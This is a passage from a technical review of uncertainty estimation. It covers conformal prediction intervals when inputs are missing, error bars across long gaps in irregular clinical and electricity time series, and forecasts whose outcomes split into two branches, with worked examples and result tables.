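$$L(m)=2z\sqrt{\beta_{\text{mis}}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{mis}\mid\text{obs}}\,\beta_{\text{mis}}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The expression under the root extends the variance formula from the first section to several missing inputs, which have coefficients $\beta_{\text{mis}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{mis}\mid\text{obs}}$ given the observed inputs. Here $m$ is the mask, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent coverage and 1.645 for 90 per cent.

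Suppose one predictor has a coefficient of 2 and a conditional variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the predictor is observed, the 95 per cent interval is $2\times1.96=3.92$ long. When it is missing, the variance rises from 1 to $2^2\times1+1=5$, and the interval lengthens to 8.77.

If 20 per cent of cases lack the predictor, calibrating a single interval length for all cases gives about 5.44. Intervals of that length cover 95 per cent of cases on average, but about 99 per cent of complete cases and only 78 per cent of incomplete ones.

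The number of missing values is a poor guide to how long a prediction interval should be. Zaffran and colleagues' main synthetic test has ten predictors, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With all ten observed, the 90 per cent oracle interval has a length of 3.29. The length rises to 5.69 when only the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 3, is missing, but to only 3.48 when the four weakest are missing. Calibrating separately for each number of missing values therefore doesn't solve the problem, as Zaffran and colleagues confirmed in a smaller example.

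A model that predicts limits could learn to widen them for some masks, but only if its inputs indicate which values are missing. Zaffran and colleagues (2024) considered linear models of the limits, with missing inputs replaced by unbiased estimates such as averages or random draws. They proved that, if values go missing independently of everything else, the intervals have the same expected length for every mask. Filling in an average can be enough to predict the mean outcome in a linear problem, but predicting intervals also requires the mask.

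### Measured coverage for different masks

The goal is *mask-conditional coverage*, where the intervals reach the desired coverage within each group of cases that share a mask. Zaffran and colleagues argue for it partly on grounds of fairness, since a patient should not receive a less reliable interval because a device failed.

They tested conformalized quantile regression on the ten-predictor problem with 20 per cent of values missing and a target coverage of 90 per cent. Average coverage was on target, but coverage fell as more values went missing. The interval lengths hardly changed with the number of missing values, even though the model received the mask as an input. Coverage was worst when only the strongest predictor remained, and for that mask it stayed below 90 per cent even with large training sets. They also removed values from real datasets, and on three of them (protein structure,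 bicycle rentals and concrete strength) coverage for the worst mask was again far below the target.

*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the failure on the same synthetic problem with half of all values missing. Imputation followed by split conformal prediction covered 90.6 per cent of outcomes on average, but only 61.8 per cent for the worst mask. More than 100 of the 1,024 masks had coverage below 90 per cent.

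The critical-care results were less extreme. Zaffran and colleagues predicted the blood platelet levels of 28,855 trauma patients from seven variables, with 7 per cent of values missing. The average coverage of conformalized quantile regression again exceeded 90 per cent, but coverage for patients with no missing values fell below that target. A model that predicts its own limits can make them too narrow for any mask, so the pattern in the one-predictor example does not always hold. The researchers left out seven masks with 200 patients or fewer, for which a model has the least data to learn from.

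### Hiding the same values in the calibration data

Zaffran and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the calibration step. For each new input, they hide whichever variables that input is missing from the calibration cases, then compute the scores. In the one-predictor example, the interval for an input without the predictor is then based on calibration cases that also lack it, and its length is close to 8.77.

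The *exact* version uses only calibration cases that can be given the same mask as the new input by hiding values. If the new input lacks temperature and pulse, this version can use a case that lacks only temperature by hiding its pulse, but it can't use a case that lacks blood pressure, because the missing value can't be restored.

The drawback is a smaller calibration set. If each of ten inputs is missing 20 per cent of the time, only about 11 per cent ($0.8^{10}$) of calibration cases are usable for a new case with no missing values, or about 27 out of 250. If each is missing 40 per cent of the time, the expected number falls to 1.5, but a finite 90 per cent interval needs at least nine. In experiments with that much missing data, the exact version often gave infinite intervals.

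The *nested* version keeps every calibration case. If the new input lacks temperature and a calibration case lacks blood pressure, the method hides both values in each when comparing them. It therefore predicts the new outcome from less information than is available, which usually makes the intervals too wide.

In 2024, Zaffran and colleagues introduced versions between these two. One used only calibration cases that lacked at most two of the values observed in the new input. Its intervals were about 5.5 per cent shorter than the nested version's when 20 per cent of values were missing, and 9.5 per cent shorter when 40 per cent were missing.

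Exact masking also corrects the interval in the two-state sensor example, provided that failures are equally likely in both states. It hides the reading in every calibration case and inserts 0 in its place, so the absolute errors are all close to 5 and the 95 per cent interval widens to about 5 ± 5.8. The model still has no in-between uncertainty. The extra width comes from comparing its predictions for the inserted 0 with the known outcomes of the calibration cases.

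### When hiding values is legitimate

Hiding values imitates real missing values only if cases with a failed sensor are otherwise like cases with a working one. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness:

- Values are *missing completely at random* if the mask is independent of the inputs, as when batteries die at arbitrary times.
- Values are *missing at random* if the chance of a particular mask depends only on the values that remain observed. An example is a nurse who takes a patient's temperature only if the recorded pulse is high.
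- Values are *missing not at random* if that chance also depends on the missing values, as when a thermometer fails in extreme heat.

The exact version achieves mask-conditional coverage if values are missing completely at random and the mask adds no information about the outcome once all the inputs are known. The 2023 proof for the nested version covered a slightly modified method and also assumed that losing an input never makes the distribution of the outcome narrower. This assumption can fail, for example, when the noise grows with a predictor, because observing an unusually large value of that predictor can leave the outcome less certain than not observing it.

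The 2024 paper removed that assumption, but its guarantee is weaker. A nominal 90 per cent interval is guaranteed to contain the true value only 80 per cent of the time for each mask, although measured coverage was usually above 90 per cent. If the nested version uses the whole calibration set, its *average* coverage is also guaranteed to be 80 per cent for every kind of missingness.

### Why rare masks need assumptions

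Could a better method guarantee coverage for every mask without such assumptions? Zaffran and colleagues proved that it could do so only by giving useless intervals for rare masks. Suppose a method has mask-conditional coverage of $1-\alpha$ for every possible distribution of the data. If mask $m$ occurs with probability $p_m$ and there are $n$ observations, then

$$\Pr(\text{infinite interval for mask } m)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-p_m\sqrt{n+1}$$

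In the ten-predictor problem with 20 per cent missing, any particular mask with five missing values has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. With 750 observations and a desired coverage of 90 per cent, the method would have to give an infinite interval at least 89.7 per cent of the time.

The proof compares two distributions that differ only in the cases with mask $m$. The outcomes for those cases are well behaved under the first distribution but can lie almost anywhere under the second. A sample that rarely contains the mask looks the same under both, so a method that covers the outcomes under the second must also give infinite intervals under the first. The result therefore applies even when the actual data are simple.

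Assuming only that the mask is independent of the inputs does not avoid the problem, because the mask might still affect the outcome directly. A doctor might skip a test after noticing signs of recovery that nobody recorded, for example. Assuming only that the mask adds no information about the outcome once the inputs are known also fails, because the rare mask might occur only for unusual inputs. With both assumptions, cases with other masks provide evidence about the rare one, and hiding values makes use of that evidence. (Some papers include both assumptions in their definition of "missing completely at random".)

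Zaffran and colleagues also tested their methods outside these assumptions, in 5 settings where values were missing at random and 11 where they were missing not at random. The methods maintained mask-conditional coverage in these simulations, but failed to do so when the mask affected the outcome directly, unless the imputation was accurate enough.

### Methods for other kinds of missingness

Three newer methods try to use more of the calibration data or to allow more kinds of missingness.

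Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case, including in their pattern of missing values. They prove mask-conditional coverage only for values missing completely at random. A second version smooths the scores across similar inputs, and under further conditions its coverage for individual inputs approaches the target level as the dataset grows.

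In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan and colleagues fill in the missing calibration values with random draws, then hide the values that the new input lacks. This makes every calibration case usable, but some cases contain invented values, and the resulting distribution may differ from that of real cases with the same values missing. Fan and colleagues correct for this by either weighting each case by the ratio of the two probability densities or keeping it with a probability proportional to that ratio.

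If the ratio is known, both versions have mask-conditional coverage for all three kinds of missingness. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the ratio provides information about the mask that the sample may lack. In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio, and the weighted version's coverage falls by at most the distance between the true distribution and the one implied by the estimated ratio.

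On the ten-predictor problem with half the values missing, the intervals were on average 30 per cent shorter than those of the nested method. Without the ratio correction, coverage for the worst mask was still about 89 per cent, so most of the improvement from 61.8 per cent came from hiding the values.

The results were weaker with 100 predictors. The weighted version covered about 88 per cent of outcomes, slightly below the target, and the version that keeps or discards cases covered 91 per cent. The average length of the second version's intervals rose only from 27.9 for the easiest masks to 28.4 for the hardest, while the oracle length rose from about 19 to 25. The model's own errors probably determined most of the intervals' length.

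*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids imputation by using decision trees that accept missing values. It combines the trees' outputs with the mask to predict the score threshold for each input. Depending on how this prediction is set up, the paper proves one of the three guarantees listed in the last row of the table.

| Method | Missingness | Guarantee for a nominal 90 per cent interval |
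|---|---|---|
| Exact masking | Completely at random, mask adds no information about the outcome | 90 per cent for every mask |
| Nested masking | Same as for exact masking | 80 per cent for every mask |
| Weighting by similarity | Completely at random | 90 per cent for every mask |
| Imputation with a density ratio | Any, if the ratio is known | 90 per cent for every mask |
| Decision trees with the mask | Any | 90 per cent whenever a given input is missing, or for each mask seen in calibration, or approximately 90 per cent for every mask |

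The approximate guarantee has an error term that depends on how well the trees' outputs and the mask represent the pattern. Fan and colleagues tested this version on intensive-care records, predicting each patient's length of stay from 300 summaries of irregular measurements. They calculated how far coverage fell below the 90 per cent target for each of 50 masks, counting masks above the target as zero. The average shortfall was below 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points when they replaced the trees' outputs with imputed values but kept the mask. The intervals were about the same length in both cases. The masks with coverage below 85 per cent rarely occurred in the calibration data.

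### What changes for time series

Successive observations in a time series are not exchangeable. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, and their typical size can change over time. If the standard deviation of Gaussian errors doubles after calibration, a 95 per cent interval covers only about 67 per cent of outcomes.

A bound in Kong and colleagues, adapted from earlier work by Barber and colleagues, describes the possible loss. Each calibration score gets a weight $\tilde w_i$, and then

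$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\text{TV}}(R,R^{i})$$

Here $R$ is the list of calibration scores with the new score at the end, and $R^i$ is the same list with the new score and score $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the two lists have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. For exchangeable data, every distance is 0, so no coverage is lost.

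In a drifting series, old scores are likely to have the largest distances, so a forecaster can give them less weight. Multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step back in time halves it after about 69 steps. But if the weights shrink too quickly, too little data contributes to the interval. With a factor of 0.9, the new case has a tenth of the total weight. The method treats the new case's unknown score as infinite, so a 95 per cent interval would also be infinite.

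The problem is smaller if each case is a separate series. In the intensive-care test, the measurements within one stay depend on each other, but stays by different patients can still be roughly exchangeable.

Time series also have many possible masks. A window of 24 readings has about 17 million, so most will never occur in the calibration data. A single unbroken outage can take only 300 forms, however, and a forecaster can hide the same stretch in complete windows from the past. This imitates a real outage only if outages don't coincide with unusual conditions, such as storms that both disable a sensor and change what it would have measured. (Intervals for the missing readings themselves are a separate problem.)

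### Why calibration cannot reveal a gap

A guarantee of average coverage does not extend to gaps between clusters of training data, even when the input is complete (see the first section). EPICSCORE, from *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025), adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the score to widen intervals where there is little or no training data. *CREDO* (2026) also widens intervals where there is little data nearby, and keeps the guarantee of average coverage.

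These methods depend on the model's epistemic uncertainty having the right relative size at different inputs, which calibration on the clusters cannot check. If the score is the error divided by the model's standard deviation, calibration multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. The mean-field error bars in the earlier network with two hidden units would therefore still be narrower in the gap than at the data, even if the calibrated intervals covered 95 per cent of a random calibration sample.

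Hiding values doesn't help here either, because the calibration data contain no outcomes for a genuine reading of 0. It can show what happens when a sensor reading is missing, since readings can be hidden in cases whose outcomes are known.

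## Uncertainty across long gaps within a time series

The right error bars for a gap in observations depend on whether the model was trained on one series or many. Suppose a nurse records a patient's heart rate until noon and then not again until 6 p.m. For a model fitted to this series alone, with time as its input, the afternoon is a gap in input space and the uncertainty there is epistemic.

By contrast, a model trained on thousands of patients takes as input a whole incomplete record and the time to predict. During training, researchers hide some of the readings and the model learns to predict them. Some hidden readings lie in the middle of long pauses, so the training data show how large the errors there tend to be. An afternoon without readings therefore isn't a gap in the model's input space, as long as pauses of that length were common in training. The model's uncertainty is about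 a missing value, which is also the outcome it predicts. If its error bars are too narrow, a likely cause is that the architecture discards how far away the observations are, or that the output can't reflect that distance.

### One series: a Gaussian process over time

If the input is time, the earlier example with observations at −1 and +1 shows how uncertainty grows with the length of a gap. At the midpoint of the gap, the standard deviation is 17 per cent of its prior value when the gap is one length scale long and 98 per cent when it is four, so it can hardly grow further. Additional observations on either side narrow the error bars.

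A patient with a steady heart rate gets the same error bars as one with an erratic heart rate if the reading times and the kernel are the same, because the variance formula doesn't use the observed values. A model trained on many patients can learn to tell the two apart.

### How attention discards the distance to the data

Many models of irregular series use *attention*, which estimates a value as a weighted average of the observations. Shukla and Marlin (2021), in *Heteroscedastic Temporal Variational Autoencoder For Irregularly Sampled Time Series*, identified two faults in their own earlier attention model, the Multi-Time Attention Network (mTAN). For a requested time $t$, this network gives each observation time $t_i$ a score $\alpha(t,t_i)$ and computes

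$$\operatorname{val}(t)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\alpha(t,t_i)}\,x_i}{\sum_i e^{\alpha(t,t_i)}}$$

where $x_i$ is the value observed at $t_i$. The network learns the scores. A high score often means that two times are close, but the network can also give high scores to distant times, for example to the same hour on the previous day.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate on the scale of the data. Subtracting the same number from every score then has no effect on the estimate, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For example, if two observations with values 2 and 4 both have a score of 0, each has a weight of 1 and the weighted average is 3. If both have a score of −5, each has a weight of 0.0067 and the average is still 3. The total weight falls from 2 to 0.013, which indicates that neither observation is informative, but the division removes this information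 from the estimate.

The second fault is in the output. mTAN is a *variational autoencoder*: an encoder turns the record into a distribution over hidden variables $z$, and a decoder turns each sample of $z$ into predicted values. By the law of total variance, the predictive variance at time $t$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}[x(t)]=\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma^2(t,z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_z\big[\mu(t,z)\big]$$

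where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance that the decoder gives for one sample. In mTAN, $\sigma^2$ is a single constant that the researchers choose using validation data. Only the spread of $\mu$ could widen the error bars in a long pause, and the encoder has already lost much of the information needed to widen it.

A constant variance makes error bars too wide near the observations and too narrow far from them. Suppose half the hidden values are close to an observation, with errors of standard deviation 0.3, and the other half are in long gaps, with errors of standard deviation 1. The best constant standard deviation is 0.74. Its 95 per cent intervals contain almost every value near the observations but only 85 per cent of those in the gaps. Using this constant instead of the right standard deviation in each place raises the average negative log-likelihood by 0.30 nats.

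### Restoring the information

Shukla and Marlin's replacement, HeTVAE, adds an *intensity pathway* that keeps what the division removes. In one version, it computes

$$\operatorname{int}(t)=\frac{\max_{i}\,e^{\alpha(t,t_i)}}{\max_{j}\,e^{\alpha(t,t_j)}}$$

The numerator takes the maximum over the observation times in this series, and the denominator takes it over those in all series. With thousands of series, some observation usually lies close to $t$, so the denominator reflects how high the score could have been. If the highest possible score is 0, a series whose highest score is 0 has an intensity of 1, and a series whose highest score is −5 has an intensity of 0.0067. For densely observed series, sums can replace the maxima.

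The network computes the intensity separately for each variable, so it can be high for heart rate and low for a blood test at the same moment. Another layer combines the intensities with the weighted averages. The decoder then outputs a mean and a variance for every requested time and variable. HeTVAE also has a second path from encoder to decoder that skips random sampling.

Allowing the variance to vary makes training harder because the model can predict a nearly flat curve and treat all the variation in the data as noise. Recovery is then slow because the gradient of the Gaussian log-likelihood with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance. Doubling the standard deviation makes this gradient four times smaller. Shukla and Marlin added a squared-error term to the training objective, which pushes the mean towards the data however large the variance is.

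### Results on intensive-care records

Shukla and Marlin tested the models on two sets of intensive-care records, 8,000 from PhysioNet 2012 with 37 variables each and 53,211 from MIMIC-III with 12 each. Each model received half the readings in a record and predicted the rest. The single-variable Gaussian process treats each variable separately, while the multi-variable one also models how the variables are related.

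| Model | PhysioNet negative log-likelihood | PhysioNet absolute error | MIMIC-III negative log-likelihood | MIMIC-III absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeTVAE | 0.554 | 0.391 | 0.666 | 0.398 |
| mTAN, fixed variance | 1.243 | 0.506 | 1.050 | 0.493 |
| Gaussian process, single-variable | 0.788 | 0.408 | 0.836 | 0.417 |
| Gaussian process, multi-variable | 0.925 | 0.418 | 0.872 | 0.412 |

On PhysioNet, HeTVAE assigned the hidden values about twice the probability density that mTAN did, on geometric average. mTAN's predictions were also less accurate, so its error bars explain only part of the difference.

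Comparing HeTVAE with the single-variable Gaussian process is more informative about the error bars, because the two models had similar accuracy. HeTVAE can adjust its error bars to the observed values and to other variables, which may explain its better likelihood. The multi-variable Gaussian process had a worse likelihood than the single-variable one on both datasets. It applies the same temporal settings to every variable, which may not suit all of them.

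To find out which changes mattered, Shukla and Marlin removed them from HeTVAE and trained it again. The table gives the negative log-likelihood.

| Version of HeTVAE | PhysioNet | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.554 | 0.666 |
| No intensity pathway | 0.654 | 0.743 |
| No squared-error term | 0.609 | 0.687 |
| No squared-error term, fixed output variance | 1.130 | 0.927 |

Fixing the output variance worsened the score by 0.52 nats on PhysioNet and 0.24 on MIMIC-III (the difference between the last two rows). The predictions were no less accurate, so the whole difference came from the error bars. Removing the intensity pathway worsened the score by only 0.10 and 0.08 nats. The fixed-variance version still had this pathway but could not use its information to set the output variance.

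These figures don't show how much of the gain came from long pauses. The fixed variance is the same for all variables as well as all times, and some vital signs and blood tests are surely easier to predict than others. An output variance that can differ between them would therefore improve the likelihood even if every record had evenly spaced readings. Long pauses may also have been uncommon among the tested values. If each reading has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, three-quarters of the hidden readings have an observed reading of the same variable immediately before or after them.

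### Longer gaps in synthetic series

Shukla and Marlin also varied the gap length, using synthetic series of 50 time points. They gave each model ten observations, with the longest gap covering 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the series. The error bars of HeTVAE and the Gaussian process widened as the gap grew. Those of mTAN stayed about the same, as did those of HeTVAE without the intensity pathway, even though that version still had a variable output variance. The intensity pathway made a much larger difference here than in the averages for the intensive-care records.

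The researchers present this result only as plots of example series, without coverage or likelihood for each gap length. But we can estimate roughly how wide the error bars should be from how the data were generated. Each series is a smoothed version of ten independent random values, spaced a tenth of the series apart, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. Given only the observations at the two ends of the gap, the standard deviation in the middle of the gap should be about 0.50 for a gap of 20 per cent and 0.67 for 40 per cent, then level off at about 0.68. A good model's error bars should therefore stop growing well before the gap covers 80 per cent of the series.

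HeTVAE's training data included long gaps, because each series kept only 3 to 10 of its 50 points. With three points in random places, the longest gap covers about half the series on average. For a model trained only on short gaps, a long gap is an unfamiliar input. An intensity pathway can indicate that the gap is long, but the model has had no examples from which to learn how much to widen its error bars.

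### Dropout as a warning of poor imputations

In *Impute With Confidence*, Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025) used a simpler measure of uncertainty on intensive-care data. They applied Monte Carlo dropout to two attention-based imputation models, ran each model 16 times on the same record, and used the standard deviation of the imputed values as the uncertainty.

They tested this on three collections of intensive-care records, with 12,859, 49,523 and 113,381 patients. Each record contained 24 hourly values for six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. They removed 30 per cent of the values in five ways. One of these removed all six vital signs for several hours in a row, as happens when staff disconnect a patient from the monitors for a procedure.

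In all five cases, the average error rose as imputed values with higher uncertainty were included. In one case, the average absolute error was 0.3 standard deviations of the data higher at the loosest uncertainty threshold than at the strictest. Leaving the most uncertain values missing also improved some later predictions of mortality.

This result is consistent with the failures of dropout described earlier. The training data had the same kinds of missing values as the test data, so the test inputs did not fall between clusters of training data. The uncertainty estimates also only needed to rank the imputed values, not be the right size. Dropout measures how much the prediction changes when units are dropped from the network, and nothing in training makes this spread match the spread of the possible heart rates.

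Weatherhead and Goldenberg did not report uncertainty by gap length, and they did not measure coverage or likelihood. They also excluded patients with more than 12 consecutive hours missing for any vital sign, so the results don't cover the longest real gaps.

### Conformal intervals for three months of missing electricity data

Electricity meters can fail for much longer. *SPLICE* (Zinflou, 2026) fills gaps of 91 days, or 2,184 hourly values, using the preceding 365 days. One network summarises each day in 64 numbers, and another predicts these summaries for the missing days. A decoder then produces hourly values from the predicted summaries and the weather during the gap, which the method assumes is known.

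The prediction intervals come from *adaptive conformal inference*, which changes the nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.05-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which narrows it. The two effects balance when one outcome in twenty falls outside its interval.

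On nine electricity datasets, the adaptive intervals had coverage of 93.4 to 95.4 per cent, compared with 86.0 to 97.2 per cent for ordinary conformal intervals with a fixed correction. But Zinflou evaluated the fixed correction only on the last test window of each dataset and the adaptive one on several windows, so part of the difference may come from the choice of test period. On street-lighting data, the adaptive intervals were wider on average than the fixed ones (2.91 against 2.57) but had lower coverage.

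A more serious problem is that the update requires the true values, which were available in the experiment because the gaps were artificial. During a real 91-day outage they are missing, so $\alpha_t$ would stay at its level from before the outage. The test windows also start one day apart. If the update windows did too, successive gaps shared 90 of their 91 days, and most of the outcomes used in each update appeared again in the next test.

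The theoretical guarantee is weak over one gap. After $T$ updates, the average miss rate can differ from 5 per cent by at most $99.8/T$. With hourly updates for 91 days, this allows a difference of 4.6 percentage points, which guarantees only about 90.4 per cent coverage. Zinflou's experiments updated $\alpha_t$ once per window over at most about 20 windows, too few for the bound to guarantee anything.

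Zinflou also generated 20 versions of each reconstruction by adding random noise to the daily summaries. The noise has the same standard deviation on the first missing day as in the middle of the gap, much like the constant output variance in mTAN. Using the 20 versions instead of a single reconstruction reduced the average CRPS by 8 per cent, from 0.198 to 0.182. If the errors were Gaussian, a spread of the right size would have reduced it by about 29 per cent, so the spread was probably far too small or far too large.

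The paper includes gaps of 7, 30 and 91 days, but it reports only reconstruction error for the 7- and 30-day gaps. It reports coverage for the 91-day gaps, but does not separate hours near the ends of a gap from hours in the middle.

### Calibration for scattered values and long blocks

*Flow matching* trains a network to turn a random starting point into a plausible complete series through a sequence of small changes. Different starting points lead to different completions, and the spread of the completions measures the uncertainty. *MissPath-FM* (Zhang, 2026) starts from a straight line between the nearest observations and adds noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at observed steps and 1 at missing steps, however long the gap is, so the trained network must narrow the spread in short gaps and keep it wide in long ones.

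Zhang used series of 48 steps and measured calibration separately for values missing at scattered steps and values missing in blocks of 5 to 20 steps. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between nominal and actual coverage for intervals with nominal coverage from 5 to 95 per cent. CSDI is a diffusion model, which generates values by gradually removing noise, and TSFlow is a flow model that starts from a Gaussian process.

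| Dataset | MissPath-FM, scattered | MissPath-FM, blocks | CSDI, scattered | CSDI, blocks | TSFlow, scattered | TSFlow, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Synthetic waves | 4.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Electricity use | 5.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| PhysioNet | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 30.9 | 30.0 |

MissPath-FM and CSDI were less well calibrated on all four datasets when the missing values formed blocks than when they were scattered. On PhysioNet, part of this may be due to the amount of missing data, because the scattered test removed 10 per cent of the values and the block test 30 per cent. The measure ignores the direction of the error, so it doesn't show whether the intervals for blocks were too narrow. A fourth model, GP-VAE, had an average difference of 50 points between nominal and actual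 coverage in every test. Since the nominal levels average 50 per cent, its intervals contained practically none of the true values.

The training data may explain why MissPath-FM did worse on blocks. Zhang trained it only on series with values missing at random steps, at rates between 10 and 70 per cent. Even at the highest rate, the chance that 20 particular steps in a row are all missing is less than one in a thousand. Long blocks were therefore unfamiliar inputs, although the model had been trained on many incomplete series.

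Zhang breaks down errors by gap length, but not uncertainty. With the standard linear path from starting point to completed series, the average absolute error on the synthetic waves with half the values missing in blocks was 0.46 in gaps of 5 to 12 steps and 0.68 in longer ones. When the starting point came from a Gaussian process over time instead, the errors were 0.30 and 0.62. Good error bars would therefore need to be roughly 1.5 to 2 times as wide in the longer gaps, but the calibration results combine gaps of all lengths, so they don't show whether the error bars widen that much.

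The Gaussian process gives a starting spread that grows with distance from the observations, but it needs a suitable length scale. Increasing the length scale from 5 to 8 steps raised the error by 41 per cent. Constructing this starting point also took 23 to 39 times as long as interpolation, so Zhang used it only in additional experiments.

### Uncertainty about several times at once

The uncertainty of a total over a gap depends on how the errors at different hours are correlated, as well as on the error bar at each hour. Suppose a meter misses ten hourly readings, and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 5 kilowatt-hours. The standard deviation of their total is about 16 kilowatt-hours if the errors are independent, but 50 if they are perfectly correlated. HeTVAE's final layer outputs a separate distribution for each time, so curves sampled from the model are not necessarily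 smooth. A Gaussian process gives a joint distribution over all times, but that distribution has to be Gaussian.

*Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series* (Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues, 2026) models the distribution of each value separately from the dependence between values. A flow model first predicts a distribution, not necessarily Gaussian, for each requested time and variable. A *copula*, which describes only how the values vary together, then links these distributions. The copula uses a mixture of Gaussians, so it can represent more complicated relationships than a single Gaussian can.

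With this design, the error bar for three o'clock does not depend on whether the user also asks about four o'clock. Some earlier models also guarantee this, but TACTiS-2 doesn't. On PhysioNet, adding the TACTiS-2 copula changed the individual distributions by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.0108. The new copula caused no detectable change, since its distance of 0.0005 was no larger than the 0.0006 between two random samples from the same distributions.

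Modelling the values together gave better forecasts of intensive-care records than treating them as independent. The joint negative log-likelihood per value fell from −0.442 to −0.745 on PhysioNet and from −0.505 to −0.835 on MIMIC-III. These scores are not comparable with HeTVAE's, because they measure forecasts of later values, while HeTVAE's measure how well it filled in hidden ones.

Training both parts together gave worse distributions for individual values. On PhysioNet, their average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −0.176 with joint training and −0.479 with separate training, although the joint training results varied widely between runs. So a model trained to describe whole trajectories can still have poorer error bars at single times. The main results of Klötergens and colleagues are averages over all forecast values, so they don't show whether the error bars widen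 correctly as the time since the last observation grows.

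## Ambiguous time-series inputs

A forecast can also be badly wrong when the history is complete and closely resembles thousands of training histories. Suppose prices rose sharply after half of those histories and fell sharply after the other half. The next price will then be far from the average of the two outcomes, and more such histories would only confirm the even split. A model that predicts the average with narrow error bars looks just like one that is overconfident between clusters of training data. But the training data cover this history, so in-between uncertainty would not widen the model's error bars.

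| Input | Similar training cases | Main uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Many, with two or more distinct outcomes | Aleatoric | A new kind of measurement |
| In a gap | None | Epistemic | Observed outcomes in the gap |
| Incomplete | Many, with the value present | Missing-value | The missing value |

Ambiguous inputs also occur in classification. Two classes of series can start the same way, so nobody can tell them apart until they diverge. Experts who score the same stretch of a sleep recording often choose different sleep stages, even though they all see the complete signal.

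### A forecast with two likely outcomes

Suppose the outcome after a given history is near −1 half the time and near +1 the other half, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 around each value. Three possible forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Average negative log-likelihood | 95 per cent region | Outcomes inside it | Probability given to values from −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two Gaussians | −0.19 | −1.2 to −0.8 and 0.8 to 1.2 | 95% | Almost none |
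| One Gaussian, fitted variance | 1.42 | −1.97 to 1.97 | Almost all | 38% |
| One Gaussian, standard deviation fixed at 0.1 | 49.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | Almost none | Almost all |

The mixture's score is −0.88 nats for the noise plus 0.69 for not knowing which branch will occur. A single Gaussian does best with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1+0.1^2=1.01$, which gives $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\times1.01)=1.42$. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.1, the score is

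$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\times0.01)+\frac{1.01}{2\times0.01}=-1.38+50.5=49.1$$

This last forecast is confidently wrong, and exact Bayesian inference about its mean would not fix it. After 1,000 such histories, the posterior standard deviation of the mean would be only about 0.003, because the data nearly determine which single narrow peak fits least badly. The error comes from assuming that the outcome's distribution has a single narrow peak, not from approximating the posterior.

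The Gaussian with fitted variance is wide enough but centred on a value that never occurs. A test of its 95 per cent interval would show only that the interval is too wide. But its central 50 per cent interval, from −0.68 to 0.68, contains fewer than one outcome in a thousand.

Whether a pretrained forecaster can represent the two branches depends on its training objective. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found 15 such models with a published forecasting objective. Four minimise squared error or something similar, so they learn only the mean, which is 0 here. Six, including Chronos-2 and TiRex, learn a set of quantiles, and the other five fit a whole distribution.

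Quantiles can show the split, but it is easy to overlook. In the example, the correct 10, 40, 60 and 90 per cent quantiles are −1.08, −0.92, 0.92 and 1.08. The gap between the middle two shows the empty region, but someone who looks only at the 80 per cent interval, from −1.08 to 1.08, can't tell the two branches from one broad peak. The median is almost arbitrary, because nearly every value between the branches gives the same expected training loss.

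Forecasts of the mean can also become nearly flat, as Wan and colleagues found for the hourly returns of 1,000 US shares. If the history explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variance in the outcome, the forecast that minimises squared error has a standard deviation at most $\sqrt{R^2}$ times that of the outcomes. If the history explains 1 per cent of the variance, the limit is a tenth. In the two-outcome example, the history explains nothing about the branch, so the best forecast of the mean stays at 0. The distribution of outcomes behind a flat forecast could therefore have one broad peak or two narrow ones.

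### Mixtures, flows and circuits

A *mixture density network* outputs the weight, centre and width of several peaks for each input:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big)$$

With $K=2$, such a network can learn the first forecast in the table. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, tested a version of it on series with bubbles, where the future has two peaks because a bubble can either continue or collapse. Their simplest process is

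$$X_t=0.9\,X_{t+1}+\varepsilon_t$$

Each value depends on the next one, so a bubble grows by a factor of about $1/0.9$ per step until it bursts. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have a heavy-tailed distribution with index $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 2$ is Gaussian and lower values mean more extreme shocks. Starting from an extreme value, the bubble lasts another $h$ steps with probability $0.9^{\alpha h}$.

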